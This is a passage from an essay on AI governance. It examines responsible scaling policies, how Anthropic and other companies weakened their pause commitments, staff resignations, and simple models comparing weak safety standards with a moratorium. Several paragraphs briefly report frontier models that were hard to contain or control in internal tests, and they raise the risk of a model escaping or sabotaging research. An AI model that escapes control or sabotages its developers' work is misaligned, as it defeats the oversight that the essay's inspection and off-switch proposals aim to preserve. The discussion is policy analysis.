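4. If those safeguards aren't ready, it stops training or release until they are.

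METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, set out this idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It thought widespread adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of a catastrophe. But it expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and meant them as a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

A conditional pause can fail at every step. A threshold may be too high, or so vague that people can argue about whether a model has reached it. Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for AI that automates AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. If AI doubled the speed of research while a chip shortage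 halved it, overall progress would stay the same, so Anthropic would not count the second condition as met. The company reworded the threshold in April and July 2026 and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

The tests can miss some of a model's abilities. In its public log of revisions, Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing those abilities out, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the results were far off. By February 2026, though, it wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached one of its AI research thresholds took more subjective judgment than it would like.

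A company can also lower its standard for safeguards as a threshold gets closer. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stronger protections to a model, Anthropic revised its security standard so that it no longer had to protect the model's weights against sophisticated insiders. The earlier standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but a company that urgently needs to meet a standard is badly placed to set it.

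Finally, the company might not stop. It can rewrite the policy or use an escape clause like the one METR suggested in 2023, which would let a company continue if other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

These weaknesses multiply. Suppose a new model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. There is an 80% chance that the policy has a threshold for the danger, a 70% chance that the tests detect it, a 60% chance that the company admits its safeguards are inadequate, and a 50% chance that it then stops instead of rewriting the policy. The chance of a pause is about 17% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). If a law made the last step 95% reliable, the chance would rise to 32%. These figures are invented, but they show why a binding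 promise would not be enough if the company still chose the thresholds and ran the tests.

### The 2023 dispute

Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and much of the argument took place over the next six weeks.

*RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023) is the most direct case for the policies. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued that people who ask for a pause must have a condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies and governments to adopt that condition. People who wanted a permanent stop, he said, could ask for a condition that no company could meet. He also thought companies would give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they would agree to strict rules for models they hadn't built yet.

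Nobody knew how to show that a model capable of taking over was safe, so under his plan the policies would leave that requirement blank until researchers could understand what was happening inside a model. He hoped that governments would have turned the policies into law by then, so that companies that couldn't fill in the blank would have to stop. He thought voluntary policies would help lead to such laws, because a government knows what to do when 80% of an industry has committed to a standard and the rest is going ahead without it.

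Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were all up to him, the world would pause immediately. He worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, had helped METR develop the policies, and was married to Anthropic's president. He doubted that enough people shared his fears to win a well-designed pause, and he thought a bad one, such as an executive order that the next president would cancel, could do harm. But he thought people who considered the danger remote could still agree to stop if tests proved them wrong. He expected that broader agreement to make regulation easier.

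Karnofsky also considered the risk that governments would treat the policies as sufficient, but thought it was fairly low. If the public wanted much stricter rules, he argued, legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum, and if it didn't, a voluntary promise to pause would be better than nothing.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on the idea, estimated in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that a very good policy, effectively implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, assuming international regulation as well as company promises. He expected even early policies to raise the chance of a pause and of effective regulation, and wrote that he would have significant reservations if he thought they made regulation harder. He also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because he thought a company that causes a 1% risk of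 extinction isn't acting responsibly.

Simeon Campos, who founded SaferAI, compared the policies with risk management in the nuclear industry. A nuclear regulator sets a maximum probability for a serious accident, and the operator has to show that a plant stays below it. Anthropic had listed worrying capabilities without saying how likely a catastrophe would be if a model had them. Campos particularly objected to METR's escape clause, because every company thinks it is more responsible than its competitors. He predicted that companies would not adopt ambitious policies unless governments required them to. He also expected legislators to accept a weak version, because they would struggle to judge the details that distinguish it from a strong one.

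Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) that he would have given every company an F. He still thought it was good for companies to start naming conditions for a pause, as a step toward not building smarter-than-human AI at all, and he did not say the policies gave companies cover. He objected that the policies let companies scale up unless something went wrong. He wanted companies not to scale up unless they could name a strong reason to do so. He also knew of no plan for what would happen if a leading company found that it couldn't proceed safely while smaller groups were not far behind.

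Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed himself Gabe made the accusation about cover. They wrote that companies were using the policies to "safety-wash" their work, and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also accused many supporters of lying by loudly endorsing the policies while privately believing that development should stop.

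The charge of lying doesn't fit Karnofsky or Christiano, who both wrote publicly that autumn that a pause would be safer in an ideal world. As one reader replied to Leahy and Gabe, someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. But a policy can shield companies from pressure for a moratorium even if nobody lies. A legislator who hears that safety experts helped write a company's policy may conclude that nobody serious wants a moratorium.

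Much of the disagreement was about whether governments would have time to correct a weak first law. Campos thought that dangerous models might arrive before they could. Supporters expected that as AI grew more important, governments would have repeated opportunities to tighten the rules.

### What happened to the promises

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, in wording quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic has since revised the policy many times, and these changes matter most for pausing:

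| Date | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | A model that can copy itself and survive on its own triggers more tests, instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | Anthropic no longer has to define the tests for the next safety level before it builds models at the current one |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
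| February 2026 | 3.0 | Recommendations for the whole industry and a few narrower promises replace the promise to pause |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Anthropic states that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate |

Anthropic's March 2025 revision of its policy dropped a duty that Christiano had praised. The largest change came in February 2026, when the company separated what it thinks the industry should do from what it will do itself.

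In version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations, both involving a model that has reached the threshold for automating AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. Elsewhere, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

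The policy therefore does not promise to stop if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. People fear a race most in that situation, and it seems more likely than either of the other two situations because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together in late 2026. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because others are taking similar risks, it must still publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve.

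OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier tied their promises to competitors' behavior. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI ruled out further development of any model whose risk remained "critical" after safeguards. The April 2025 version still called for a halt at "critical" capability until OpenAI had worked out adequate safeguards. But it allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and judged that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it would put a model on hold or take other precautions if the safeguards weren't ready. In 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

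### Why Anthropic gave up its promise

Anthropic's official reason is that total risk depends on every developer. It wrote that if one company stops, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

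Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the promise had begun to do harm. The old policy implied that Anthropic would soon have to protect its weights against attackers backed by governments. He saw no plausible way to do this within two years without slowing down so much that it amounted to a pause. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably waste effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would also have been extremely damaging to the company, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made an unreasonable decision under that pressure, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

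Karnofsky also argued that a company that stops when it can't prove safety might stop long before it can persuade anyone else to. Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025 because it couldn't show that the risk from weapons was low, but more than nine months later, after a large randomized trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought that in early 2026 a company that stopped without such evidence would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also thought that a company in the lead is a more credible advocate for a general halt than one that has dropped out.

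Whether a pause by one company reduces risk depends on how its competitors respond. Suppose three leading developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Together they create a risk of 5.9%. If one pauses for the year and the others' risk stays the same, the total falls to 4.0%. The other two would each have to reach about 3% to cancel the benefit. That is possible if they win the first company's customers and hire its staff, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence of an effect that large. Even then, a 10% chance that the pause would lead governments to halt the other two immediately would lower the total to 5.3%. So the decision depends a lot on how the public would react.

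Karnofsky judged that reaction five months before the attack on Hugging Face. By September 2026, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI, and Amodei had called for a coordinated slowdown. A pause by Anthropic that autumn would probably have been better received than one in February. Karnofsky allowed for such changes. He argued against promising a unilateral pause in advance, but wrote that one might become a good idea as politics and evidence changed.

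Critics said Anthropic had broken a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when this would be dangerous. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if its leaders can change the commitment once they decide that a pause is a bad idea. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of this. The policy had always let Anthropic make changes, including in response to competitors, but he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

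A promise that can be withdrawn so easily may affect pressure for a moratorium mainly before anyone needs to keep it. From 2023 to early 2026, Anthropic could point to a written pause commitment when people asked why the government shouldn't impose a pause. It lost that answer when it gave up the commitment. Karnofsky acknowledged this when he suggested that regulators might conclude from the change that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and he agreed with that conclusion.

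### Which predictions came true

| Who | Prediction or warning in 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Governments would use company policies as a basis for hard regulation | Several laws require frameworks, but none sets a capability at which training must stop |
| Karnofsky | Policies would help to create wide agreement on conditional pauses | Most voters agree with the idea, but the leading companies have weakened their promises |
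| Christiano | Policies would make a pause and effective regulation more likely | OpenAI has paused some training, but after public incidents |
| Campos | Companies would not adopt ambitious policies without government action | The best framework scored 34% in late 2025 |
| Soares | A company might be unable to proceed safely while others were close behind | Anthropic gave this problem as its reason for dropping the promise |
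| Leahy and Gabe | Policies were making a moratorium look extreme | A pause is popular with voters, but no government has adopted one |

Supporters were right that company policies would influence law. Karnofsky observed that much of the most promising AI regulation consists of requiring companies to have such policies. He also found legislators much more willing to require what companies already did than anything new. This helps ordinary precautions spread, but it makes a voluntary promise to pause less likely to become a legal duty, because no company had shown that it would keep such a promise if that required a great sacrifice.

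Hubinger seems to have accepted this. In a reply in the same discussion that is evidently his, he wrote that his case had always depended on policies turning into regulation, and that this was now "extremely unlikely to happen". California's law was already in force by then, so he must have meant rules strict enough to stop a company. He had also hoped that 80% of the industry would adopt such policies. Of the 20 companies that eventually signed the Seoul commitments, 12 (60%) published a framework, and most of the frameworks were weak.

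So far, the critics have been more accurate about the companies than about legislation. Campos doubted that voluntary policies would get much stronger within a few years, and Anthropic did weaken its central promise. The 34% score comes from the organization he founded, so it isn't an independent test of his prediction, though the Future of Life Institute's grades were also low. Legislators did get further chances to act, as supporters had expected. California passed SB 53 a year after its governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois followed. But legislators haven't yet passed the strict rules that supporters had in mind.

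Nobody can say whether company policies made a moratorium less likely overall. The governor objected to SB 1047 partly because a law aimed only at the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, not because companies already had their own policies. Karnofsky thinks the weak demand for regulation since 2023 counts more against people who wanted an immediate pause than against supporters of conditional ones. Leahy and Gabe could reply that the policies helped keep demand weak. The survey experiments on preemption make that plausible, but none tested a promise to pause.

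### Whether any company has paused under its policy

As far as is publicly known, no company has stopped training a frontier model because a test showed that the model had crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025 Anthropic had the required protections ready when it needed them, so it didn't have to pause, which is how the policy was meant to work. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse without the policy, because the work needed help from people across the company who had other priorities. The fear of having to pause may therefore have reduced harm without causing a pause.

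In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of the model's hacking ability, but said its scaling policy hadn't required this. OpenAI's pause in training later that year looked more like a conditional pause, but it followed a break-in that another company had discovered, and OpenAI did not say in advance which safeguards would be enough for training to resume.

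Both companies acted on their own judgment. This is encouraging for people who trust that judgment, and it suggests that a company can pause without having promised to, but it is weak evidence that written conditions cause pauses. A supporter of the policies could fairly answer that no model had yet clearly met the conditions for a full stop, so that part of the promise had never been tested. Anthropic withdrew the promise when such a test seemed likely within two years.

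### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

The dispute has since moved from what companies promise to whether people who care about safety should work for them. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). On October 8 Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

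One argument for leaving is a version of Leahy and Gabe's 2023 complaint that safety researchers softened their public statements to keep their ties with companies and "pressure them" from within. A respected researcher's presence can reassure customers, legislators and new recruits whether or not the pressure works. Leaving removes that reassurance, and a former employee can describe the danger with an authority that outside campaigners lack. The surge of attention after Coxon's resignation suggests that leaving can add to pressure for a moratorium, though the break-ins had already made people more receptive.

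An employee who stays at an AI company can influence decisions that outsiders don't hear about. Karnofsky wrote that company policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports on the risks of its models, and staff can report possible breaches anonymously. Anthropic has to show outside reviewers a full report only in limited circumstances, such as when a model can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. If the most worried employees resign, those who still receive the reports may be less likely to object.

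How much good an employee does by staying also depends on who would replace them. If the replacement would do nine-tenths as much for safety, staying adds only the remaining tenth. That tenth might matter a great deal in a senior post and very little in a large team. An employee whose work mainly makes models more capable has a weaker case for staying than one who can delay a release. Resigning may achieve little if nobody outside the company hears why. A group that threatens to leave together has more power than the same people leaving one at a time.

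Hubinger, for example, stayed and now leads alignment science at Anthropic. *AISN #81* reported his estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade is above 10%, although he considers current models low-risk. The two views are compatible, since he may think his work lowers the risk from later models. But outsiders can't easily distinguish this reasoning from that of someone who has a good salary and would rather not resign. The same problem arises with a company that says it must stay at the frontier to make AI safer.

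Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that by November, many employees who had stayed at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

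Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse, but it would do much less about a model that escapes from the company or sabotages its research. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Moratorium campaigners should therefore be careful about counting an unreleased model as a pause, because the company may be using it to build the next one.

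Employees who are unsure whether to leave could make a conditional commitment by writing down what would make them resign and giving it to someone outside the company. This would have some of the same faults as a company's promise, since they could set the condition too high, fail to hear about the evidence, or change their minds when their shares become valuable. But unlike a company, an employee who leaves doesn't have to worry that the firm will fall behind its competitors, and others can easily verify a resignation.

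## Weighing the harm prevented against a less likely moratorium

Campaigners, legislators and AI company employees have to take a position on weak rules before anyone can measure how those rules affect pressure for a moratorium. They can at least use simple arithmetic to work out how much a rule would have to reduce the chance of a moratorium before it did more harm than good.

### A test for net harm

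In this comparison, the harm that frontier AI would do with neither a standard nor a moratorium equals 1. The chance of a moratorium is m without the standard and m′ with it. If development continues, the standard removes a share r of the harm. If the harm is a single catastrophe, r is the proportion by which the standard reduces its probability. We assume for now that a moratorium removes all the harm and has no drawbacks.

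Without the standard, the expected harm is 1 − m, because harm happens only if there is no moratorium. With the standard, it is (1 − m′) × (1 − r). The standard raises the expected harm only if

m − m′ > (1 − m) × r / (1 − r)

The left side is how much the standard lowers the chance of a moratorium, and the right side is the largest reduction at which the standard is still worth having.

Suppose a moratorium has a 10% chance and the standard removes 30% of the harm. The standard would then increase expected harm only if it lowered the chance of a moratorium by more than 39 percentage points, but that chance can fall by at most 10. Even if the standard reduced it to zero, expected harm would fall from 0.9 to 0.7.

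If the chance of a moratorium starts at 50%, the same standard can lower it by up to 21 points, to about 29%, before it does net harm. A weaker standard that removes only 10% of the harm can lower it by less than 6 points, to about 44%, before doing the same.

Under these assumptions, a standard can't do net harm if r is at least as large as m. The counsels-of-desperation objection is therefore strongest where a moratorium is likely and the standard is weak. This may explain part of the disagreement between Taylor and Wasserstrom. Taylor was defending rules for war in general, and nobody expected to abolish war soon, while Wasserstrom was worried about a particular war that the United States might leave. They could have agreed on how many lives the rules saved and still disagreed about whether to campaign for the rules.

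### Trying the test on AI

Nobody has measured r for an AI standard, but there are some worked examples. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a legal cap on each company's risk, based on outside assessors' estimates, might lower the chance of losing control during a full-speed takeoff from 75% to about 40%. That makes r about 47%.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, starts from the same 75% risk and models three companies racing for commercial leadership. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the risk would fall to 53.6%, so r would be about 29%. A common limit on the computing power used to make models more capable would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lower the risk to 4.1%. Development would continue under that limit, so it is a standard, but it would prevent nearly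 as much harm as a perfect moratorium.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, has no such limit. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits, without penalties. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up, though the audits could lower the risk somewhat.

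Guesses about m are no firmer. The AI Futures Project has also proposed a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Its staff gave something like that deal a 5–20% chance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from late July 2026. Since then, voters have told pollsters they support a pause, and company leaders have called for a slowdown. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration saw slowing down as a threat in itself, because it expected China not to pause.

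| Standard | Share of harm removed | Does net harm if a 20% chance of a moratorium falls below | Does net harm if a 50% chance falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that cuts yearly risk by a twentieth at four of five companies | 2.4% | 18% | 49% |
| A quarter of computing power for safety research (Gan) | 29% | Never | 30% |
| Risk cap with outside assessors (AI Futures Project) | 47% | Never | 6% |

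The first row uses the earlier example of five companies, each with a 2% yearly risk, over ten years. If a moratorium has a 20% chance, the rule in this row is the only one of the three that can do net harm, but it only has to lower that chance by about two percentage points to do so. Such a weak rule would probably make people give up on a moratorium only if they overrated it. So campaigners should worry most about a rule that does very little but looks impressive.

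### Relaxing the assumptions

If the standard raises the chance of a moratorium, it can't do net harm as long as it also removes some harm from the activity. It could be worth having even if it made the activity slightly more dangerous. For example, a rule that added 10% to the harm would break even if it raised the chance of a moratorium from 50% to about 55%. I would not want to defend that rule to the people it hurt, since the extra harm would be much easier to demonstrate than the higher chance of a moratorium.

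*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives some reason to think that standards and moratoriums can advance together. It argues that the conditions under which a moratorium would serve a country's own interest may be closer than people assume. Part of its evidence is the growth of safety institutions since 2023, including a network of government safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form. But growing alarm about AI could explain both the institutes and the better prospects for a moratorium, so the fact that they coincide isn't evidence that one caused the other.

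A standard can also let the activity grow. If it removes 30% of the harm from each unit of activity but reassures customers enough that activity rises by 20%, it reduces total harm by only 16%. Suppose the chance of a moratorium would be 50% without the standard. The standard then does net harm if it lowers that chance below about 40%, whereas without the growth in activity the threshold would be about 29%. If activity rises by 43%, the standard no longer reduces total harm, so any drop in the chance of a moratorium makes it harmful on net.

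Some of the harm may happen before a moratorium begins, and a late moratorium prevents much less of it. Suppose 40% of the harm happens before the moratorium, and the standard reduces this early harm too. A standard that removes 30% of the harm then can't increase the expected total, even if it eliminates a 50% chance of a moratorium. But a standard might delay a moratorium that was coming anyway, as the whaling limits probably did. Suppose the chance stays at 50%, but the standard delays the moratorium until 40% of the harm has happened instead of 20%. A standard that removes 10% of the harm then raises the expected total from 60% to 63% of what it would be with neither a standard nor a moratorium, while one that removes 30% lowers it to 49%.

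Countries and companies may only partly comply with a moratorium. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the slowdown deal. The chance is 75% in his group's other example, so the deal would remove about 80% of the harm. If a moratorium also removes 80% of the harm, and a standard removes 30% of whatever harm remains with or without a moratorium, the standard does net harm only if it lowers the chance of a moratorium from 50% to below about 18%.

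A halt in one country might achieve far less. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading country that pauses for 12 months and uses the time for safety research while a rival keeps racing. The pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world only from 99% to 94%, so even a standard that removed 3% of the harm would be worth giving up a 50% chance of the pause. This result assumes that the rival remains dangerous after the leader has built AI that surpasses top human experts. If the rival stops being dangerous at that point, the same pause leaves a 29% risk.

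The risk also depends heavily on what the rival learns from the leader. When the leader restricts research instead of pausing it, the modeled risk is 90% if the rival makes no extra safety effort and 35% if it adopts the leader's safety knowledge. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced work to steal.

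Finally, a moratorium has drawbacks. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue for an eventual international halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, but they acknowledge that it would slow the benefits from AI and be difficult to implement. If the lost medicines and other benefits were worth a fifth of the harm avoided, a standard that removes 30% of that harm would be worse than no standard only if it cut the chance of an otherwise perfect moratorium from 50% to below 20%.

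Kokotajlo worries that companies would keep accumulating chips during a halt, so if it collapsed they might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. His group therefore wants the two countries to be able to destroy each other's newer data centers if the deal fails. Suppose a moratorium has an 80% chance of holding and preventing all the harm, but a collapse would make the harm 50% larger than if there had been no moratorium. On average, the moratorium would remove 70% of the harm. Suppose also that a safety standard would remove 30% of whatever harm would otherwise occur, with or without a moratorium. The standard would then do net harm only if it reduced the chance of a moratorium from 50% to below about 10%.

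### Designs that keep a moratorium possible

Legislators can try several ways of writing a standard so that it does less to reduce the chance of a moratorium, but nobody has tested whether any of them works for AI. Most of the evidence from other fields shows whether a feature makes a rule more effective, not whether it keeps a stronger rule possible.

An expiry date forces legislators to return to the subject, but the date matters less than what happens if they do nothing. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semiautomatic weapons for ten years, and it didn't replace the ban when it expired in 2004. An AI standard that expired in the same way could leave the public with neither a standard nor a moratorium.

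The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a clear case of a partial standard turning into a ban. Rich countries at first promised only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the 1990s. But the treaty had no expiry date, and it required them to review the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. That year they agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The reviews helped, but scientists had also found more damage and manufacturers had developed substitutes. AI companies have no comparable substitute for frontier models.

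Under Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN*. Any delay by officials would therefore prolong the pause instead of letting development continue. This protects the moratorium, but it also gives companies a strong reason to press for weak rules quickly. The bill's separate, permanent ban on superintelligence would limit what they could gain from weak rules.

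#### Fixed stopping conditions

A standard can include the conditions under which work must stop. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gave the example of a model that could coach a novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If the novice would have a substantial chance of success, perhaps more than 10%, the developer should not release or even store the model until adequate safeguards were in place. People who doubt that such a model is coming soon would expect this condition to require little more than testing, so it can keep moderates in a coalition that would split over a demand for an immediate halt. Karnofsky conceded that such conditions are poorly suited to harms that build up through many small incidents.

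American nuclear reactors, for example, must shut down if important safety equipment fails and the operators can't restore it within the time their license allows. Operators do comply, with government inspectors stationed at the plant and a license to lose. The AI companies that wrote their own stopping conditions had no such inspectors or license, and they weakened the conditions.

The FRONTIER Act's power to stop a company depends on the Commerce Secretary's judgment that a catastrophic risk is imminent. A secretary who didn't want to stop a company could decide that the risk wasn't imminent. The AI Futures Project suggests a numerical limit instead, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a similar limit, where a company that reaches it slows down just enough to stay within it and moves the freed computing power to safety research.

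A numerical cap on the risk of human extinction is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, and warns that a poor version of the cap could displace rules that are harder to game. A limit on computing power would be cruder, but an inspector could check compliance without estimating that risk.

#### Public reports and outside inspection

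Public reporting of breaches can make companies comply more often. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to give customers a yearly report that includes any violations of drinking water standards, and the larger ones have had to mail it. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied utilities in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing requirement cut violations by 30–44%. If AI companies responded similarly, reporting would raise r as well as give campaigners evidence.

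The attack on Hugging Face suggests that disclosure can also increase interest in being able to stop AI. Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Bills usually take longer than two days to write, so the disclosure may have affected only the timing. Under the White House accord, by contrast, auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the company has no new duty to tell the public what they find.

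The reliability of outside inspection depends heavily on who hires the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment in which they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an over-limit reading as within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

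The White House accord is closer to the old system in Gujarat. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it requires an independent auditor but doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the government license the organizations that assess companies. Inspectors also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a government check before each release would constrain developers only as far as the testing agency could keep up. It suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government inspectors might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

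Inspection is probably the feature most useful to a later moratorium. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt AI development on demand. They argue that even people who don't want a halt now should want the ability to order one. Inspectors who already know where the chips are and how companies use them would provide much of that ability.

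#### Admitting that the standard is not enough

Stating a standard's limits honestly is the easiest safeguard, and the only one here with experimental evidence about support for a stronger policy. In the carbon tax experiments, the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax when people were told that the nudge would do little. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Emily Ho, one of the researchers, concluded that governments could use nudges without undermining stronger policies if they set realistic expectations.

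But the statement has to reach people, and other messages can get more attention. The White House accord says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Most people who heard about the accord probably heard more from Trump than from its text. Even a widely read admission may not help much if it is vague. The promise in the Partial Test Ban Treaty's preamble didn't prevent decades of underground tests. A statement that named the remaining danger and set a date for dealing with it would be harder to ignore.

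### Whether an advocate can support both

Wanting a moratorium is consistent with supporting a weaker standard until there is one. Kokotajlo, for example, recommends the slowdown deal, but also limits on how much computing power companies spend on research, better tracking of chips, and protection for whistleblowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty for a long halt, also includes a plan to reach the full agreement in stages.

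Dividing limited time and money is harder. Suppose a campaign group can spend a year either raising the chance of a moratorium by one percentage point or adding five points to the chance of a standard that removes 30% of the harm, and that the standard has no effect on the chance of a moratorium. If that chance is 10%, work on the standard prevents 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.35% of the harm, compared with 1% for work on the moratorium. If the chance is 50%, work on the standard prevents only 0.75%, so the group should work on the moratorium. A group that was right to promote standards in 2023 might therefore need to change its priorities if a moratorium has since become much more likely.

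Advocates can also support a standard while opposing some of its clauses. For example, they could support the incident reports and audits in the original FRONTIER Act but oppose its bar on state rules, because removing the bar would keep stricter state laws possible without weakening the federal law.

Sometimes legislators will offer a standard only if campaigners stop asking for a moratorium. The test can then show how good the standard has to be. The deal reduces the expected harm only if

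r > (m − m′) / (1 − m′)

If the deal would cut the chance of a moratorium from 20% to 5%, the standard has to remove more than about 16% of the harm for the deal to be worth accepting. Campaigners should ask the legislators for evidence that the standard would do this, and refuse the deal if they can't provide any.
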